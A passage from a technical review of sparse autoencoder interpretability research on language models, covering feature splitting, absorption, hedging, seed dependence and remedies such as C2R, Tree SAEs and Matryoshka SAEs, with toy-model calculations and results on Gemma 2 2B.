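Some latents in the wider SAEs each closely matched several latents in a narrower one, which suggests that these wider-SAE latents combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network with separate features for three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine can have one latent for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The smaller SAE's "blue" latent then appears to have split into blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, although the network has no separate features for these combinations.

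To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. Theirs had 2,304 latents, used about four to reconstruct each of 49,152 directions, and explained 55% of the variance in those directions. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of size 3,072.

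This is good evidence that wide dictionaries reuse a smaller set of directions, but weaker evidence that the language model builds its concepts from the same parts. The meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and the wrong answers in the five-way test were random latents, which are easy to rule out. Shi and colleagues also point out that the method uses only decoder weights, without testing activations or interventions.

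A network could benefit from representing some combinations of features separately. Bricken and colleagues discuss latents for the word "the" in physics text. If the network only added the effect of "the" to the effect of physics, it would favour words that suit either one. A separate feature could favour only the nouns that follow "the" in physics.

### Choosing a level of detail

Dictionaries of several widths may be useful, even if no width gives the one correct set of features. Chanin and colleagues note that a single latent for the letter L is more convenient for some purposes, while separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L are more convenient for others. Bricken and colleagues suggest using small dictionaries to summarize a model's features.

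Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's width to suit the task, and their tests support this. The width at which a single latent best predicted a labelled property varied across eight datasets. On two other datasets, removing one concept without disturbing others generally worked less well in wider dictionaries.

I find this reply convincing for base64 and the letter L, where a person can describe both the broad latent and the narrow ones. It is less convincing for the ten latents that share the feature for the order of two names, because nobody can say what finer distinction they make. Extra width also cannot provide every level of detail. Zhang and colleagues prove that no group of ReLU latents can pick out a concept by all firing together if an activation outside the concept lies between activations inside it.

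### Where the divisions fall

The objective can favour splitting without determining how a feature is divided. Suppose an SAE has only three latents for the coloured shapes and can activate only one at a time. It can learn one latent for each colour or one for each shape. If all nine combinations are equally common and all six features are equally strong, the two dictionaries have the same loss, so the seed can determine which one a run learns. If the colours are stronger, the colour dictionary has the lower loss, and a run that keeps the shape dictionary is stuck at a higher loss.

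With nine latents this tie disappears, because every combination can have its own latent. A circle has ties at any width, because rotating all its evenly spaced latents by the same angle leaves the average loss unchanged.

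## How specific latents absorb general features

When a dictionary gains narrower latents, a broad latent may remain but stop firing on some of the inputs it seems to describe. Chanin and colleagues, who named this effect absorption, found a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for "short" fires instead. Nobody would guess such an exception from the broad latent's description, whereas a person can describe both of the latents that result from a split into capital and lowercase L.

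### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four true features. The features are perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has strength 1 whenever it appears. The parent feature, u₀, appears in 25% of inputs. The child feature, u₁, appears in 5%, and only with the parent. The other two appear independently, each in 5% of inputs.

They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million activations. When all four features appeared independently, the SAE learned one latent for each feature. When the child feature appeared only with its parent, the SAE learned an absorbing pair of latents instead of the clean pair. The table gives idealised weights for both pairs, with decoder directions of length 1 and offsets of zero.

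| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, clean | u₀ | u₀ | Every input with the parent |
| Child, clean | u₁ | u₁ | Every input with the child |
| Parent, absorbing | u₀ − u₁ | u₀ | The parent without the child |
| Child, absorbing | 1.41u₁ | 0.71(u₀ + u₁) | Every input with the child |

Both pairs reconstruct every input exactly. When the parent feature appears alone, the parent latent fires at strength 1 in both pairs. When both features appear, the clean latents each fire at 1. In the absorbing pair, the parent latent's response is 1 − 1 = 0, and the child latent fires at 1.41, which gives u₀ + u₁ on its own. The only difference is therefore in sparsity, since the absorbing pair represents the two features together with one active latent instead of two.

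| Input | Share of inputs | Clean L0 | Clean L1 | Absorbing L0 | Absorbing L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.271 |

Chanin and colleagues' proof lets the length of the decoder directions vary, so in their version L1 also falls to 0.25. SAEs usually fix that length, and in the trained SAE described in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the child latent fired at 1.42, close to the 1.41 in the table.

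Absorption changes the parent latent's encoder row but not its decoder direction. The decoder direction has to stay at u₀ because the parent latent still reconstructs inputs that contain the parent alone. The encoder row gains a negative component that switches the parent latent off when the child appears. The child latent's decoder direction then includes the parent direction, but its encoder row only has to detect the child, since the child's presence guarantees the parent's. Inspecting only the parent latent's decoder direction would therefore not reveal the absorption.

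Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss never rises on the way from the clean dictionary to the absorbing one. They measure the degree of absorption with a number δ from 0 to 1. The parent's encoder row is u₀ − δu₁, and the child's decoder direction is u₁ + δu₀ before any rescaling. The reconstruction is exact for every δ. With decoder directions of length 1, the two activations on an input with both features are 1 − δ and √(1 + δ²), and their sum falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ increases. The clean dictionary is therefore not a local minimum under an L1 penalty, and training would not settle there from any starting weights. Tang and colleagues' theorem on absorption showed only that suitable encoder weights exist, and this calculation shows that the absorbing dictionary also has a lower loss.

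The saving is smaller for rarer children, because it applies only to inputs that contain the child.

Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2, which allows an average of two active latents per input, on 12 perpendicular features. Ten features each appeared independently in 15% of inputs. The other two were a parent, which appeared in 40% of inputs, and its child, which appeared in 60% of those. An input therefore contained 2.14 features on average, slightly too many for each to have its own active latent. Absorption lowers the average number of active latents required from 2.14 to 1.90, so the SAE can reconstruct more of the other features. The trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern.

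### When the parent's strength varies

Absorption adds no reconstruction error in the first toy model because parent and child always appear together at the same strengths. When the parent's strength varies from input to input, one latent with a fixed direction can no longer reconstruct both features exactly. Chanin and colleagues tested this case and found that when both features appeared at strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22.

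These numbers are consistent with the parent latent supplying whatever part of the parent feature the child latent leaves out. At an activation of 1.27, the child latent adds about 0.78 of the parent feature. The parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent feature's strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call the weakened firing in the first two cases partial absorption. A test that counts only silent latents would miss it.

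Absorption can occur even when co-occurrence isn't perfect. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the child feature appeared with the parent 95% of the time. With a weak L1 penalty, the parent latent fired at 0.61 when both features were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone. With a penalty four times as strong, the parent latent stopped firing on inputs with both.

The stronger penalty made the reconstruction worse when the child feature appeared alone. In that case, the child latent fired at 0.70 along a direction about halfway between the two features, so the reconstruction contained roughly half of each and had a squared error of about 0.5. Whether the objective favours full absorption under an imperfect hierarchy therefore depends on how heavily it weighs sparsity against error.

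### When several children appear together

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, make a similar comparison for an L0 penalty. Their inputs contain k children, each the sum of a shared parent direction of length 1 and a perpendicular direction of length α that belongs to that child alone. A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs the input exactly for a penalty of λk. A single parent latent costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent latent alone is cheaper when

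λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With two children and α² = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 1.0.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues call the parent-only outcome absorption, but they distinguish it from the failures that Chanin and colleagues measured. In the parent-only outcome, the specific latents disappear into a general one, which is closer to merging. The threshold therefore can't predict when a "starts with S" latent will miss a word.

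Their model does support Chanin and colleagues' argument in another way. In the dictionary with one latent per child, every decoder direction already contains the parent direction, as the absorbing child latent's decoder direction does. As in the base64 example, a separate latent for the parent would only increase the penalty, because reaching zero error would take k + 1 active latents instead of k.

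### The word "short" in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by prompting it for the first letters of words. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and then a line with a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". They trained a probe on the model's activations at the new word and looked for the SAE latent whose encoder row was closest to the probe's direction.

In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 matched the probe for S and detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it added a similar amount of the "starts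 with S" direction.

Two ablations tested whether the model used this contribution:

1. Chanin and colleagues set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered it by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5.
2. They removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's decoder direction and repeated the test. Latent 1085 no longer had a significant effect.

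The second ablation shows that the model did not rely on some other part of the "short" latent. This is strong evidence of absorption for this word, but one word can't show how common it is.

Absorption may also explain some of the uneven results when Chanin and colleagues tried to change a word's first letter. They set the latent for the original letter to zero and activated the latent for another letter. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, and it worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

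### How common absorption is

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues repeated the following test for each letter:

1. Use their test for splitting to find the main latents for the letter, which may be one latent or several.
2. Find words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those words, using a gradient-based approximation.
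4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second-largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe correctly identified as starting with the letter.

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0. This fits the loss calculation, since a wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, and saving an active latent helps more when L0 is lower. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, L1-trained SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

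Raising L0 is only a partial remedy. At higher L0, the main latents missed fewer words but also fired on more words that started with other letters. The L0 with the best F1 score differed between letters.

The test probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases in which the main latents still fire weakly, as in partial absorption, and cases in which several latents share the general direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first-letter information to a later position in the prompt, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

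*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version of the absorption metric without ablation, so it no longer measures whether the model uses the probe's direction. It counts full absorption when every main latent is inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along that direction. A second score, mean fractional absorption, also includes cases where the main latents fire too weakly.

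### Whether the seed affects absorption

If the objective favors absorption, longer training shouldn't remove it. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Five runs on 500 million tokens had an average absorption rate of 0.191, and one run on 1 billion tokens had a rate of 0.215. The increase is no larger than the usual variation between runs, so it doesn't show that absorption grows with longer training, but there is also no sign that absorption fades. By contrast, the unstable share that Gerasimov and colleagues measured fell early in training before levelling off.

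The total rate is fairly repeatable. Its 95% confidence interval over the five runs was ±0.024, which implies that single runs typically differed from the average by 0.02 to 0.03. Runs with the same rate could still miss different words. For example, the latent for S might miss "short" in one run and "small" in another. There seems to be no published comparison of the absorbed words between seeds.

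The loss gives some reason to expect absorption to affect the same words in different runs, because absorbing the general feature lowers the loss more when the specific word is common. But absorption requires the word to have its own latent. If a dictionary has too few latents for every word, different runs may give them to different words. The objective would then favour absorption in every run, but the seed would determine which words the general latent fails to fire on.

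Chanin and colleagues found that the letters with the most absorption varied widely between the Gemma Scope SAEs. This doesn't show whether the random seed affects which letters have the most absorption, because the SAEs differed in layer, width and sparsity, and the DeepMind interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all of them used the same seed.

The usual matching rules could also fail to detect the difference. Suppose one run learns the clean pair from the toy model and another learns the absorbing pair. The parent latents have identical decoder directions, and their encoder rows have a cosine similarity of 0.71. For the child latents, the encoder directions are identical and the decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. All of these values are above 0.7, so both latents count as shared even under the strict rule. If two child latents had absorbed the parent feature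 instead of one, the parent's encoder cosine would fall to 0.58 and it would fail the strict rule, but it would still count as shared under a rule that used only decoder directions. A better test would list the words that each run's latent for S misses and measure how much the lists overlap.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, because the two respond differently to training choices.

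| Change in training | Differences between seeds | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| More active latents per input | Increase | Decreases |
| Longer training | Decrease | Increases |
| More latents in the dictionary | Increase | Increases |

The two columns agree only for width, but they should agree in every row if absorption caused most of the differences between runs. This is good evidence that something else causes most of them, although absorption could still cause some. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their SAEs, but they give this little weight because those SAEs were trained on feed-forward blocks, and researchers had mostly used the absorption test on the residual stream.

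### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Because absorption lowers the loss, the proposed remedies change the objective or restrict the weights. The simplest restriction is to tie the weights, so that each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction. Absorption requires the two to differ. The parent's encoder row has a negative component along the child's feature that its decoder direction lacks, and the child's decoder direction contains a parent component that its encoder row lacks.

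Suppose a tied SAE had the absorbing decoder directions, u₀ for the parent and 0.71(u₀ + u₁) for the child, and zero offsets. If the parent appeared alone, the child latent would also fire, at 0.71, and the reconstruction would be 1.5u₀ + 0.5u₁, for a squared error of 0.5. If both features appeared, both latents would fire and count the parent twice, for a squared error of 1. The clean pair, u₀ and u₁, has no error on either input, so tying the weights makes absorption increase the reconstruction error.

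In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tied SAEs recovered all the true features. They still recovered them all with ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions had to overlap slightly, but the reconstruction error was no longer zero.

The remedy was less successful on a real model. The follow-up post *Broken Latents* describes tied JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B that still showed absorption or something similar. It uses more toy models to look for the reason. With eight latents for four independent features, an untied SAE learned a duplicate latent and a latent for a combination of two features. A tied SAE learned the four features, and its other latents died. It still recovered the true features when some were children of another.

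Tied SAEs mixed features together when they had fewer latents than features. In one test, an SAE had five latents for 20 features, and two of the features appeared only when a third did. The latents for those two features each included part of the third. Tying the weights pushes latents towards perpendicular directions, which didn't help because the mixed latents were already perpendicular. This case is more relevant to language models, because a dictionary for a language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features.

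*Broken Latents* also tests a penalty based on how strongly a latent fires. In the toy models, a mixed latent fired strongly on its main feature and weakly when the shared parent appeared alone. The penalty pushes each latent's direction toward being perpendicular to inputs on which the latent fires at less than 70% of its recent maximum. This restored clean latents in the toy SAEs, although in one test the SAE stopped representing the parent, the feature that contributed most to the reconstruction error. The method hasn't yet worked well on language models, probably because weak and strong activations are harder to separate there.

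### Penalising similar latents across a batch

Jin and colleagues' method, C2R, keeps separate encoder and decoder weights and adds a penalty. An L1 penalty treats each input separately, whereas C2R considers how latents behave over a whole batch:

1. For each latent, find the other latent with the most similar decoder direction.
2. For each of the two, take the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch.
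3. Add the two results and multiply by the squared cosine similarity of the decoder directions, or by zero if the cosine is negative.
4. Average this over all latents and add it to the training loss with a chosen weight.

The toy model shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose that in a batch of 100 inputs, 20 contain the parent feature alone and 5 contain both the parent and the child. In the clean dictionary, the parent latent fires 25 times at strength 1 and the child latent 5 times, so step 2 gives √25 = 5 and √5 = 2.24. In the absorbing dictionary, step 2 gives √20 = 4.47 and √10 = 3.16.

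| Measure | Clean | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| Total L1 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two square roots | 7.24 | 7.63 |
| Squared cosine of the decoder directions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum multiplied by squared cosine | 0 | 3.8 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, but the batch penalty favours the clean pair. The cosine also keeps the method from penalising unrelated latents, because their directions are nearly perpendicular.

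Jin and colleagues describe C2R as having a theoretical guarantee, but it holds only under a condition. In this batch, the sum of the square roots falls until δ is one third, where it reaches 7.07, and then rises. Their proof therefore covers only pairs past such a threshold. Of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked, 88.1% met the condition. For the rest, only the cosine factor pushes towards the clean dictionary.

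The measured improvement is large. Each row of the table compares BatchTopK SAEs with and without the penalty, at k = 100.

| Model and layer | Absorption, BatchTopK | Absorption, with C2R |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, average of five runs | 0.191 | 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The first row is the strongest evidence, since the others compare single runs. C2R's lead over OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire, is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap. OrtSAE's absorption rate averaged 0.082 in the five-run comparison. Repeated runs matter when results are this close. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that on several other benchmarks the seed determined which of four similar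 SAEs scored best. Chanin excluded the absorption benchmark because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest absorption rate in Jin and colleagues' comparison, 0.036, but reconstructed slightly less well.

C2R did not clearly worsen reconstruction. Jin and colleagues scored how closely the language model's predictions matched the originals when reconstructions replaced its activations, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.963 with C2R and 0.962 without it. This is surprising if absorption frees latents to reconstruct something else. The benefit of those freed latents may be too small to affect this score, or ordinary training may have failed to find a dictionary that was about as good and absorbed less. These explanations can't be distinguished using this score because it isn't the reconstruction error that BatchTopK training minimises.

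The method has other drawbacks. Comparing all 65,536 latents with each other would be slow, so Jin and colleagues searched for similar latents within random groups of 8,192 and applied the penalty only every fifth step. They report that the penalty adds slightly more training time than OrtSAE, which adds under 10%. The share of dead latents rose from 0.06% to 0.90%. Doubling the penalty's weight reduced absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but lowered the prediction score from 0.963 to 0.952. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

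### Making specific latents depend on general ones

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build a hierarchy into the SAE itself:

1. They divide the latents into layers and assign each latent either to a parent in an earlier layer or to a root that places no restriction on it.
2. A latent can fire only if its parent fires.
3. The first layer has to reconstruct the input alone, then the first two layers together, and so on.
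4. During training, they periodically reassign latents that have been silent for more than 10 million tokens, favouring parents with a large accumulated error.

A "short" latent whose parent is the "starts with S" latent can't replace it, because the child can fire only when its parent does. The second rule alone would still allow the parent to fire very weakly. The third rule discourages this, since the first layer must reconstruct as much of the input as it can without help from later layers. But a "short" latent attached to the root can fire without the S latent, so the design doesn't rule out absorption.

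Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. On the first-letter test, the Tree SAEs absorbed less than TopK SAEs and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. They also reconstructed activations better than both. Tree SAEs absorbed less than Matryoshka SAEs when both had 6,000 latents, and about as much when both had 49,000.

The main drawback is a large number of dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure. They doubt that better reassignment can solve this and suggest softening the strict rule for when a child may fire. The structure can also contain meaningless parent-child pairs. In one Tree SAE, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. The pair satisfied the rule that a child fires only when its parent does, even though the concepts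 are unrelated.

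## How correlated features merge into one latent

Absorption can occur only if the specific feature has its own latent. When the dictionary is too narrow to provide one, training lowers the loss by tilting the general latent towards the missing feature, so that it partly reconstructs both features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect feature hedging.

### One latent for two features

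A simple example has two perpendicular features of strength 1, a parent (1, 0) and a child (0, 1). The parent appears alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, and the other 60% are empty. The SAE has one latent and no offsets, and it uses the same unit vector d as its encoder row and decoder direction.

On an input x, the latent fires at x·d and leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − (x·d)². The average of ‖x‖² is 0.5 whatever the latent does, so the average error is

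0.5 − dᵀMd,

where M is the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ. Its rows are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), because the parent appears on 40% of inputs, the child on 10%, and the two together on 10%. The best d is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is 0.430 and the eigenvector is (0.96, 0.29), about 17° from the parent.

| Input | Share of inputs | Error, pure parent direction | Error, best direction |
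|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 30% | 0 | 0.084 |
| Parent and child | 10% | 1 | 0.445 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

A small tilt of θ radians adds about θ² to the error when the parent appears alone and removes about 2θ when both features are present, so a small enough tilt lowers the average error however rare the child is. A rarer child only makes the best angle smaller. If the parent still appeared on 40% of inputs but the child on only 1%, the best angle would be 1.5°. If the child accompanied the parent on 30% of inputs and the parent appeared alone on 10%, it would be 40°.

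Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for directions between the two features and found a single minimum, at a mixture. Because the merged latent minimizes the loss, neither a different seed nor longer training would separate the features. Comparing runs would not reveal the problem either, because two runs that hedge in the same way learn the same direction. Even if one run learned the pure parent direction, its cosine similarity with the merged latent would be 0.96, far above the usual threshold of 0.7.

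### Which correlations cause hedging

SAEs usually have a decoder offset, which changes the result for some pairs of features. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 when feature 1 is present and does not fire otherwise. When it does not fire, the output comes only from the offset, so the offset should contain the average amount of feature 2 on those inputs. When the latent fires, it should supply what the offset lacks. If both features have strength 1 when present, the best amount of feature 2 in the latent is the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present minus its probability when feature 1 is absent.

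This difference gives the right sign in all four cases where Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs. Feature 1 appeared on 25% of inputs in each case.

| Relation | Probability of feature 2 with feature 1 | Without feature 1 | Difference | Feature 2 in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive if the L1 penalty is weak |
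| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

In the independent case, the latent contained a single feature, but the offset contained feature 2 at strength 0.2, as predicted. In the hierarchical case, the child's component in the latent was about a quarter of the parent's. This is more than 0.2 because the encoder row also tilts toward the child, so the latent fires more strongly when the child is present. The eigenvector calculation, which includes this effect, gives 0.24.

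An L1 penalty helps prevent merging only when features are positively correlated. A latent that contains a positive amount of feature 2 also fires weakly when feature 2 appears alone, and the penalty discourages that extra activation. With λ = 0.1 the latent learned feature 1 alone, whereas with λ = 0.001 it hedged by mixing in feature 2. In a hierarchy the child never appears alone, so there is no extra activation to penalise. In the 30% and 10% example, a penalty of λ = 0.1 moves the best angle by less than 0.2°. With anti-correlated features, the negative component in the encoder row makes the latent fire less, so the penalty does not discourage that component.

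Adding a second latent solved the problem for both the positively correlated and the anti-correlated features, even with the weak penalty. Correlation therefore causes this kind of merging only when the dictionary has too few latents.

### How hedging differs from absorption

With a hierarchy, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. The two distort the parent latent in different ways.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
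|---|---|---|
| Part of the objective responsible | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Latent for the child | Missing | Present |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Parent's encoder row | Gains a positive child component | Gains a negative child component |
| Parent's decoder direction | Gains a positive child component | Stays the same |
| Relation between the features | Any correlation | A hierarchy, or nearly one |

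Narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption therefore makes hedging worse. Tying the weights does not prevent hedging, because hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way. This would explain why the tied SAEs in *Broken Latents* mixed features when they had too few latents.

Shi and colleagues point out that a network may itself merge correlated features, in which case a dictionary that merges them describes the network correctly. Toy models avoid this ambiguity because the experimenter chooses the features. In a language model, calling a merged latent a mistake requires separate evidence that the network keeps the features apart.

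### Adding latents to a trained SAE

Researchers cannot measure the tilt directly in a language model, whose true features are unknown. Chanin and colleagues instead test a prediction. If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, then providing one should draw that part out. Their test has these steps:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens and make two copies.
2. Add 64 randomly initialised latents to one copy.
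3. Train both copies on the same further 250 million tokens.
4. For each original latent, take the difference between its decoder directions in the two copies.
5. Measure the length of this difference within the space that the 64 new decoder directions span, and subtract its length within the space of 64 random directions.
6. Average the result over the original latents to get the hedging degree.

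The unextended copy controls for the additional training. The test uses decoder directions because absorption leaves the parent's unchanged.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree fell sharply as width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, but no SAE reached zero. Layer and L0 made little difference, except that BatchTopK SAEs with very low L0 hedged somewhat more. BatchTopK SAEs also had higher hedging degrees than L1-trained ones, as expected if the L1 penalty prevents some of the positive mixing.

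The experiment directly shows that existing latents move when the dictionary gains capacity, partly along the new latents' directions, as hedging predicts. However, the random directions are an easy baseline to beat. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, 64 random directions capture only about a sixth of a typical vector's length. Trained latents point in directions where activations vary most, and ordinary drift during training is probably concentrated in those directions too, so some of the measured movement may have nothing to do with hedging. The measure is also unsigned, so movement towards a new latent counts the same as movement away from it.

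The trend with width is also hard to interpret because adding 64 latents enlarges the smallest dictionary by half but the largest by only 0.1%, which disturbs the narrow SAEs much more. An SAE with 65,536 latents can also score low even if much hedging remains, because 64 new latents can take over only a few of the missing features.

A case study on an L1-trained SAE with 8,192 latents avoids the problem of sign. Chanin and colleagues added one latent, which came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in HTML. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. Hedging predicts this parent and child relationship, although this is the most extreme case from one experiment.

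### Too few active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if it lets too few latents fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. One feature is positively correlated with the other four.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, when the shared feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each gained a positive component of the shared feature. This second SAE started from the correct dictionary, and training moved it away. When the correlation was negative, the four latents gained a negative component instead, and when there was no correlation, the latents did not mix features.

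Merging features can reduce the error when the sparsity limit keeps some of them from being represented separately. Suppose latent i fires on an input that also contains feature j, but the limit keeps latent j from firing. Adding a small amount ε of feature j to latent i's direction reduces the error on that input by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths, and raises the error on other inputs only in proportion to ε². Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that, for a tied TopK SAE without offsets, the true dictionary is not a local minimum if some inputs contain more than k features.

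They also cite this proof to explain the negative components, but it does not explain them. Feature strengths are positive, so without an offset the first small change is always towards a positive component, even for independent features. Offsets probably explain the experiments better. As in the single-latent case, an offset can supply the average amount of an omitted feature, so the latents only need to correct for correlation, and their components can be positive or negative.

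Negative components could be common in language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They suspect that these mixtures make steering unreliable, since activating one latent would change many unrelated features.

In a larger test with 50 features, an average input contained 11. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent, while one with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Ranking SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore favor the trained SAE over the correct one. In *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a much larger synthetic benchmark, stronger correlation similarly raised explained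 variance but made latents slightly worse at detecting features.

The same 50 features also show path dependence clearly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs whose L0 moved gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and stayed there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the true features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. Both had the same final objective, so the difference came from the path L0 took during training. The second SAE may be in a local minimum, although 5,000 steps gave it little time to recover. Sparsity warm-ups that begin with a weak penalty approach the target L0 from above, which was the safer direction in this experiment.

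### Choosing L0

Nobody knows how many features an average input to a language model contains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating a suitable L0 from the decoder alone. They train SAEs at many values of L0 and compute the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions in each SAE. If two latents contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of the same extra feature, and their own features are perpendicular, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ instead of zero. More mixing should therefore raise the average.

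In the test with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the SAE had only 25 latents, the average was lowest near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features an input contains on average. The latents at that L0 were cleaner than at other values, but they still hedged because the dictionary was too narrow.

For language models, the curve rises steeply when L0 is too low, and the point just before that rise matters most. In both Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, that point was at an L0 of around 200, where small groups of latents were also best at predicting labelled properties of text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an L0 of about 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

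The method is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding an exact optimum. Some curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and at an L0 of 750 one BatchTopK SAE appeared to have some latents that fired too often and others that fired too rarely. The argument for the measure also assumes that features are perpendicular. Related features, such as base64 letters and digits, may share part of their direction, so the correct dictionary need not have the lowest average cosine. Shi and colleagues report that scores for decoder directions and scores for when latents fire peak at different L0 values.

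TopK runs with different seeds agree less as k rises, and Song and colleagues' most consistent TopK SAEs on Gemma had a k of only 80. If the right L0 is closer to 200, choosing the k with the best agreement may select a dictionary that mixes features in the same way across seeds.

### Nested dictionaries

Wider dictionaries reduce hedging but increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address the absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and require the first m₁ to reconstruct the input alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the errors:

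‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the first mⱼ latents, and training adds the usual loss term for dead latents. The largest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B had levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Broad features reduce the error on many inputs, so they tend to occupy the early positions.

The toy model of absorption, in which 20% of inputs contain the parent alone and 5% contain both features, shows why this works. Suppose the inner level contains only the parent latent. If the child latent absorbs the parent, the inner level outputs nothing when both features are present, and its squared error is 2 instead of the 1 that a clean parent latent would leave. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the average squared error. With an L1 penalty at both levels, it reduces the average penalty by only about 0.08λ, or 0.03 at λ = 0.4, so it no longer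 lowers the total loss.

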